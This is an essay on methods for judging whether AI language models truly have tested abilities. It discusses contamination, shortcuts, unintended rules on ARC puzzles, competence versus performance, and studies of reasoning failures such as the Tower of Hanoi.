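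Even choosing correctly on this pair doesn't prove that the animal reasons. It could give each item a single strength, based on past rewards, and always pick the stronger of the two. For it to get all four training pairs right, A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and so on down to E. B would then be stronger than D, and the animal would pick B without ever comparing the pairs it learned.

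A researcher can separate the two explanations by giving the animal many extra rewards for choosing D over E. An animal that relies on accumulated reward should then lean towards D when offered B and D, while one that has put the items in order should still choose B.

Researchers can also look at errors. People, pigeons and macaques all do better when the two items are further apart in the order, so B against F is easier than B against D. This fits both the idea of items arranged along a mental line, where neighbours are easy to confuse, and the idea of strengths, because items further apart differ more in strength.

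Allen (2006) adds that researchers have refined the reward-based explanations mainly to fit the five-item task. It is unclear whether these explanations would work for a monkey tracking the ranks of dozens of others. *Relational learning*, a research summary from a Drake University laboratory, suggests that animals of the same species can solve the task in different ways.

Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o versions of the task, and it made no mistakes on chains of three or four items. They then gave it chains of seven items in a single prompt, with statements about which of two neighbouring items was bigger. GPT-4o scored 97% when the items were animals in their true order of size, 92% when they were random strings of characters, and 78% when the animals were in reverse order, so that the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training.

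The drop to 78% suggests that the model's knowledge of real animals affected its answers. That knowledge can't explain the 92% on random strings, which looks more like inference. But the model did best on pairs near the start and at the very end of the list, which suggests that the prompt gave the pairs in order. If so, the model could have answered correctly by choosing whichever item appeared first. Shuffling the pairs would test this.

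The last version copied the animal experiment. The model saw two unrelated words at a time, chose one, and learned whether it was correct. It mastered each of the six neighbouring pairs within three to five trials. On new pairs it scored 40%, roughly what guessing would give. (The researchers say they left out the ends of the list, which leaves six new pairs.)

They conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. A learner with one strength per word would have passed, so the model had probably stored each pair as a separate fact. Rane and colleagues describe chimpanzees that similarly scored above 90% at picking the picture that matched a sample. Further tests showed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules, one for each situation, and had no general idea of matching.

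The test may not have been fair. A person who took the words for unrelated pairs might also have guessed, but the experiment didn't test any people. Feedback on one pair at a time suits a pigeon, which can't read a list of statements, but there's no particular reason to think it suits a language model.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Researchers can also tell a general ability from a narrower one by varying the materials. In one experiment that Rane and colleagues describe, pigeons memorised the answers to a matching task when it used 24 pictures but learned the general rule when it used up to 768. Another experiment tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so the researchers kept the total area the same. The shapes then got smaller as their number grew, which gave the monkeys a different clue. The researchers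 ended up using seven sets of pictures, each designed to remove a clue other than number.

Seven may not have been enough. A control excludes only the explanations that someone has thought of, and experts can miss the right one. Before the experiments with Hans, Stumpf expected any hidden signal to be a faint whisper, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed. In 2007, Hamlin and her colleagues thought of upward movement but not of bouncing.

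Pfungst's deliberate signals reduce this problem because they gave direct evidence of what controlled Hans's tapping, as well as eliminating alternatives. Pfungst could choose a number, right or wrong, and make Hans tap it by moving his head. The infant researchers never had that degree of control and had to rely on critics to find explanations they had missed. Mitchell notes that such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI research, where reviewers often dismiss a repeat of someone else's experiment as "incremental".

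## Right answers reached without the tested ability

Clever Hans tapped out correct sums without doing arithmetic, and a language model can also answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested. It may have seen the question in training, adapt the answer to a similar question, or follow a rule that happens to give the right result. Researchers often call these shortcuts. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists all three among the reasons benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do. Each needs its own control, because a model that hasn't seen a question before may still answer it correctly by following a rule that happens to work.

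### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because that data covers a large part of the public internet, where popular tests circulate with worked solutions. A model may have been trained on an entire exam, which is much more exposure than a job candidate gets from reading one puzzle the night before an interview.

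One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said most of its training data ended in September 2021. The same month as the release, the programmer Horace He gave the model 20 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If its ten successes had been spread at random among the 20 problems, the chance of all ten being old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000.

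The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and Professional Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy contest problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted after 12 September. A rise in difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because contest problems don't become that much harder in a week. Current models solve new problems much harder than these, so the result is now mainly useful as an example of the method of comparing older and newer problems.

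Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried three ways of detecting it on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged 13.8% of them because the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A flag shows that a question is online, but not that any model trained on it. They also estimated that contamination added about four percentage points to the models' accuracy. They assumed this gain rather than measuring it, multiplying the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by a fixed 0.4.

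GPT-4o then reworded 100 questions. One version used different words, and another described the key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, about four fifths of the models' lead over guessing remained even with the indirect wording. The other fifth did not necessarily come from memory, because working out who or what is being described is an extra step that would lower people's scores too. Nobody gave these questions to people.

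The paper reports drops of almost 20 points in law and ethics, but some of the experiment's details are doubtful. The average score on the original questions is 66.0% in the breakdown by subject and 61.5% in the breakdown by model, and these should match. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, although its developer had reported about 91% on the full test. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the experiment collected or read the models' answers.

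For the third method, Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the *wrong* options, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced the hidden option word for word, but the other models did so 13% to 21% of the time. This is good evidence that those models had seen at least some of the questions, because the exact wording of a wrong answer is usually hard to guess.

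The paper's headline figure of 72.5% memorised questions is much less convincing. It also counts partial matches and cases where the model restored a word missing from the question, which the paper compares with picking a word at random from the dictionary. Language models are trained to fill in words from context, and people can often do it too. Even a hidden answer option is easy to guess if the others are 2, 4 and 8. Running the same procedure on questions written after the models were trained would show how often they succeed without remembering the test.

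### The bar exam and the comparison group

A score on unseen questions can also mislead if people compare it with the wrong group. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and that this put it around the 90th percentile. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez argued that the percentile was far too high because it seemed to be based on the scores of people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July.

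| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers (OpenAI's claim) | about 90 | not given |
| July test-takers | below 69 | about 48 |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62 | about 42 |
| People who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

GPT-4's 298 points placed it above most candidates in the first row but above fewer than half of the people in the last. It still scored comfortably above the pass mark in every state that used the exam. The last row is the relevant one for comparing it with practising lawyers, especially the essay column, since lawyers write arguments more often than they answer multiple-choice questions. Martínez's estimates describe a model from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

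### Coaching in people

People can also raise a score by preparing for the test. Hausknecht and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in Selection*, pooled studies of people who took a cognitive ability test more than once. Scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about four IQ points. The gain was larger when people had been coached or took exactly the same test again.

Practising a test seems to teach people mostly skills specific to that test, such as recognising the kinds of pattern it uses. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) found in 64 studies that scores rose least on the tests that best measure general ability. If practice made people more intelligent, scores on those tests should rise most. The correlation between a test's loading on the general factor and its score gain was −1.00 after statistical corrections. This evidence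 is indirect, and the correlation is perfect partly because of the corrections.

After coaching or contamination, a better score therefore may not mean more ability, but the error from contamination can be much larger. A four-point gain from coaching rarely changes what an employer would conclude about a candidate, partly because people forget most of what they read. In He's experiment, the score was either perfect or zero depending on the date of the problems.

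### Adapting the answer to a similar question

A model that has never seen a question may still have seen thousands like it, and may fill in an answer from those without having the general ability. Mitchell's post calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Searching for exact copies of the question won't reveal approximate retrieval. Researchers look for it by changing a question so that the familiar answer is wrong but the reasoning required stays the same.

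Martha Lewis and Mitchell did this with letter puzzles. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. One test used questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models a made-up alphabet instead. If t and m swap places, for example, m comes after s, and the answer to the same question becomes pqrm. In other versions, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its successors up to GPT-4 did substantially worse. The models' skill seemed to depend partly on the usual alphabet, which appears in their training data far more often than any other order.

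Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require the solver to keep track of each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which these models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. On this account, the model could make the analogy but not do the counting. Both sides could be right, since a model can partly understand "next in the sequence" and still rely on the ordinary alphabet whenever it has to find the next letter itself.

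*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina et al., 2024) tested models on versions of a puzzle that differed only in their numbers. In one version, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model must say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Someone who sees this will solve every version. The models of 2024 often answered six, and their success rates varied widely with the numbers. They did well on simpler questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they could evidently read the problem and add.

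Those swings are stronger evidence than the errors. A model that had worked out the relationship might make occasional mistakes, but its accuracy shouldn't vary much with the numbers used. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Repeating the sibling problem would reveal little because it is now famous and newer models were probably trained on the answer, so researchers would need to change the relationships as well as the numbers.

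### ARC and unintended rules

Even when the questions are new, a model can take the third route and find a rule that the test's designer never thought of. Researchers have studied this most closely on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

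ARC was hard for AI systems for years, but in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of unpublished puzzles. Models usually receive ARC's coloured grids as tables of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. The choice of digits is arbitrary, but a model can find patterns in them that a person looking at the colours would not see.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues checked whether models solve such puzzles in the intended way. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the set, people scored well above every program tested. By 2025, o3 got 76% of the 480 test grids right when it received them as digits and could run code, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures.

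Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state the rule it had used, and compared these rules with ones people had written in the 2023 study. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and must return the middle one, which is the rule a person gave. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and produced the right answer, but it doesn't use position in the row.

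The table covers only the grids that each solver got right. The three models all date from the first half of 2025.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit the examples | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
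| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell summarises this as about 70% for the models and 90% for people. The figure for people is 91.1% if we leave out the rules that nobody could classify, but those are almost a fifth of the total. If all of those rules were bad, people did no better than o3. That is very unlikely, since online volunteers who write a vague sentence often have a good idea in mind, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

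The stated rules also have to reflect how the models got their answers. In the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the grid matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time, whether or not the grid was correct. But a model could have found the answer one way and written a matching rule for it. The rules also varied between runs: when the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. It is therefore safer to say that these models often used unintended rules than that a particular model solves a particular puzzle by a shortcut.

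In another experiment, which didn't rely on what models write about themselves, the researchers replaced the ten digits in the puzzle grids with symbols such as ! and ?. This should make no difference to someone who has found the intended rule. The average score of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, ARC's successor. The model may have relied on the digits, or it may have had more trouble reading grids made of punctuation. Either way, most of its success on the original ARC did not depend on the digits.

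An unintended rule isn't necessarily worse. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same tricks if they saw digits instead of colours, which nobody has tested. They also say that unusual patterns can be valuable in science. They object to reading a high score as proof of the kind of reasoning ARC was meant to measure.

Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the models saw pictures instead of digits, o3 produced the correct grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. For Gemini the figures were 6% and 24%. Misreading the images explains these gaps better than potemkin understanding, the failure to use a concept one can define. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and letting o3 use image-processing code raised its accuracy from 6% to 29%.

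### More test grids for each rule

A shortcut that works on one grid by luck should fail on some others with the same rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, around the same 16 concepts. They tested eight publicly downloadable models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

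Some of the gap would appear even without partial rules, though it looks like strong evidence of them. A solver that knew the right rule and drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. The study doesn't separate drawing errors from wrong rules, and it didn't test people. The models it tested were well behind the leading ones of 2026.

In the same study, the eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. The models could have memorised the originals from their training data, but the new puzzles could also be harder. The new counting puzzles, for example, require the solver to draw the count as coloured stripes over the grid, which is more complicated than the separate bars in the originals. The models ranked similarly on both sets, so a buyer comparing them would have reached much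 the same conclusion from either.

Mondorf and colleagues also measured how similar Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity was after it had read the examples for different puzzles. In up to 73% of comparisons, the activity was more similar for two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that didn't. Chance would give 50%. At the same point in the model, the figure for puzzles with the same intended concept was 64%. The model thus seems to have formed representations that apply across puzzles, although they match the designers' concepts only loosely. The researchers haven't shown that it uses them to produce its answers.

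### ARC results in late 2026

The newest systems have also largely mastered the later versions of ARC. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same score and says the system had no internet access.

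ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

The score depends heavily on how the tester connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, the model carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning.

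| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores are probably the better guide to what a model can do under good conditions, while the standard scores allow a fairer comparison between companies. A person with amnesia who had to play from notes would also do worse.

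These results weaken the earlier suspicions about shortcuts for current models, because the games are unfamiliar and a player with a false idea of the rules will usually get stuck within a few levels. But nobody appears to have repeated the ConceptARC analysis of stated rules on these models, so we don't know whether their ideas about the puzzles have become more like a person's. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, according to the organisers, a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzle worlds lack the complexity of the real world.

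### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that models do more than repeat what they have read comes from mathematics, because an unsolved problem has no published answer to memorise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that within a few months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 working with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

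This rules out memorised answers as a general explanation of what the best models can do, and also rules out the kind of luck that gave Claude Sonnet 4 the middle colour. A false rule can still produce a correct grid, but the checker rejects a proof unless every step is right. The models also do more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of them were counterexamples.

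Even an open problem can be contaminated, because someone may have written down part of the answer without publishing it. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that its model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But one disputed case can't account for hundreds of results across mathematics.

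The results leave open how much of the success comes from recombining known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that a favourite trick of his turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and adds that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If recombination can settle questions that defeated experts for decades, it is a real and useful ability, even if it is called retrieval. Testers need to know how far from familiar material it still works. ARC Prize plans to test part of this in 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

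Open problems also show what a model can do at its best, whereas an exam is supposed to show what it usually does. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly 9% of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. A proof is worth having however many other attempts failed, but anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem needs to know about the failures too.

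For other tests, how much contamination matters depends on the subject. A model that proves new theorems can almost certainly answer a school algebra question without having memorised it, so contamination is now a minor worry there. The same proofs are much weaker evidence about a law exam. There is no equivalent of Lean to reject bad legal arguments, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A high score on old bar exam questions could still depend heavily on memory, and a tester would need new questions to find out.

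Some researchers now use unsolved problems as a test. Epoch AI runs one called *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports the test's second solution. Each question works only once, because a published solution can end up in the next model's training data.

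## What a wrong answer to an easy question shows

Models that have helped solve open problems in mathematics also fail some questions that a child could answer. If a human candidate for an accounting job couldn't say how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the interviewer would wonder whether the candidate could read or count at all.

The mistake counts heavily against a person because competent people almost never make it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an interviewer is 90% sure a candidate is competent. If competent candidates miscount once in 200 tries and incompetent ones half the time, a miscount should lower the interviewer's confidence to about 8%. Now suppose the candidate is a language model, and that models able to do the job miscount 40% of the time and those unable to do it 60% of the time. The same mistake should lower the interviewer's confidence only from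 90% to 86%. A failure is therefore informative only if a system with the ability would rarely fail in that way.

### Different orders of difficulty

Models don't seem to find the same questions hard as people do, so a model that misses an easy question may still answer a harder one, which interviewers tend to assume a person couldn't do. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese state exams by how well students did on them and by how well each of eight models did. The correlations between the students' ranking and the models' rankings ranged from −0.14 to 0.35. Students found the 2025 mathematics exam hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. With only 18 exams, the study could have missed a moderate correlation for any one model. Students also choose some of their subjects, so an exam's average partly reflects who took it.

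*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions at three levels. On the six topics that models found hardest, the people did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to chance at every level. The models' scores were flat partly because the researchers had picked the topics with the models' lowest average scores. The result still shows that a model can be unable to answer a beginner's question, perhaps because its training data contained little about the topic.

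The order of difficulty isn't fixed even for one model. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and the share of students nationwide who got each one wrong. Giving models more computation to reason with changed which questions they solved, as well as how many.

### Performance and competence

Since Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that performance may not reflect competence, because testers often present the task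 differently to people and machines.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics may perform badly despite having it. Researchers already look for the equivalent of cheating when a model does well but, Millière and Rathkopf complain, rarely look for the equivalent of panic when it does badly.

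One kind of anthropocentric bias, called *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that when a model fails a test, it must lack the ability being tested. The model may have failed because of something else the test requires. Hu and Frank, for example, tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when judged by which sentence they assigned the higher probability. Those models were better at tracking grammar than at answering questions about it.

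A model may also need more computation than the tester allows. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" for the blank after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. In other experiments, small networks had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still made errors, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with the method.

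Unequal test conditions can also make a model look less capable than it is. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

The second kind of bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means treating any strategy that differs from the human one as no real competence. A model that adds numbers by a method no person uses can still add if the method works on new numbers. A model that only looks up memorised sums can't add, because it fails on new ones.

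*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of why researchers should overlook people's slips but count those of models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Researchers can avoid this by testing people and models under matched conditions and either excusing slips for both or counting them for both.

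Someone who believes in a model's competence can explain away any failure by saying that the conditions weren't "ideal", for example by blaming the format of the question. This excuse is credible only if the model succeeds once the tester removes the supposed obstacle. The change must also leave the model to do the work that the test was meant to measure, just as a teacher can fairly give a nervous student a quiet room but not the worked solution. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend studying the model's internal workings to find out what caused the failure.

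### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, people widely shared conversations in which leading models said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. The mistake looks absurd to people, who see the word as a row of letters, but the models did not receive it that way.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into chunks, or *tokens*, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. This shortens the text, so processing it takes less computation. One of OpenAI's tokenisers cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers. The model can't tell from the number for "berry" alone that the chunk contains two r's, just as a listener can't tell from the sound of a word whether it has a double letter.

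A model can learn spellings indirectly, from dictionaries and from text in which people spell words out. To answer the question, it has to recall the letters in each token, pick out the r's and add them up. A tester can find which step fails by typing the word with hyphens between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model now answers three, it had trouble accessing the letters. If it still answers two, it probably can't keep count, which Millière and Rathkopf describe as a common weakness in models that can't run code or reason step by step.

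Neither result would be much evidence of mathematical ability. A person who knows algebra learned to read and count first, so failing to count letters would cast doubt on every skill that depends on those two. A model doesn't learn in that order, and it doesn't need to know how words are spelled to solve an equation. The failure did matter to anyone who wanted help with a crossword. It also showed that the models would state a wrong count confidently, which is a separate fault.

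### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Tokenization can't explain the failures that Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones.

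The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them a correct method to follow made no real difference. Claude 3.7 solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

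Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore scored models as failing puzzles that nobody could solve. They dropped those cases in a revised version and noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway.

Lawsen's other main objection, that a full list of moves might not fit in a model's maximum output, holds up less well. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available were enough for a 12-disk solution, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Lawsen suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge their limits, and quoted a model's statement that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early would leave a correct,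 unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This spared the models from writing out 32,767 moves, but it also removed much of the task, because such programs are a standard textbook exercise and the computer running the program works out the moves. The result shows that the models could state the method, but it doesn't show whether they could follow it themselves.

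Some of the collapse follows from arithmetic, because one wrong move ruins the solution. The table shows how often a solver would finish if it had the same chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

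A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability, but it can't fully explain these results. A model that almost always gets 31 moves right should usually get well past move 40 in a longer puzzle. Claude 3.7 also got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The models seem to have made more errors per move as the puzzles grew.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so length was no longer an obstacle, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. It reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of people is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty,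 because with a four-person boat one pair can stay aboard and ferry any number of others across.

The finding about the tower still stands. Reasoning models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long series of simple steps, even when they were given the method and had enough room to write. That is a weakness in execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes failures on simple tasks that have been made longer to execution, not to an inability to reason. It reports that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and that step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect.

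The evidence for the broader conclusion about reasoning is much weaker. The Apple study didn't test people, many of whom would also make a mistake somewhere in writing out 255 moves from memory. Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on running code by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The ban makes sense for measuring what a model can do unaided, but the result is less useful for predicting how a model will perform when it can use a computer.

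Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reported similar collapses on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that the models use rules of thumb. The table above shows why this doesn't follow, and their paper uses the same formula. Nobody appears to have published a Tower of Hanoi test of the leading models of late 2026.

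### Surprising failures as evidence of a missing ability

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, makes the best case for taking mistakes on easy questions seriously. Its author accepts that developers could train a model to do any of the tasks in the post, but is worried that models hadn't already learned to do them from so much other training. If a model's skills don't extend to something a schoolchild could manage, they probably won't extend to problems that are really new.

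One example was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and came back. GPT-4.5 reported that it had carefully found the minimum of 30 moves, but the true minimum is 15. When the author began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, however, Claude named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. Other examples came from fiction. In one, a character left a jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene she touched the object in her pocket as if she were wearing the jacket.

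Readers soon reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini could solve the sliding puzzle, at least two of them by writing a search program. Another reader solved it by hand, using only typed text as a model would, and kept losing track of the pieces. Some of the difficulty evidently came from not having a board to look at. The author had been 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, and lowered this to at most 30% after the discussion.

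The author had also said in advance that later success on these particular tasks would not count as evidence against the argument. That is fair, since developers could have trained on them, but the argument would be impossible to refute if the author dismissed every new success this way. The post does make a testable prediction that models would keep improving on benchmarks while producing few novel results. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and recent models have succeeded at ARC's unfamiliar games. Both count strongly against the prediction. The author also expected little progress in fields where a computer can't check the answer, and results in mathematics can't settle that part.

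### Humanity's First Exam

Anyone who wants to know whether the odd failures have gone away has to keep writing new easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues did this at Google in mid-2026 for *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026). They studied widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

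Each original question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. With four tries, they could produce a correct answer in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Some weaker models did far worse, and for one of them the share of families answered correctly was 80 percentage points lower under the strict standard than under the lenient one.

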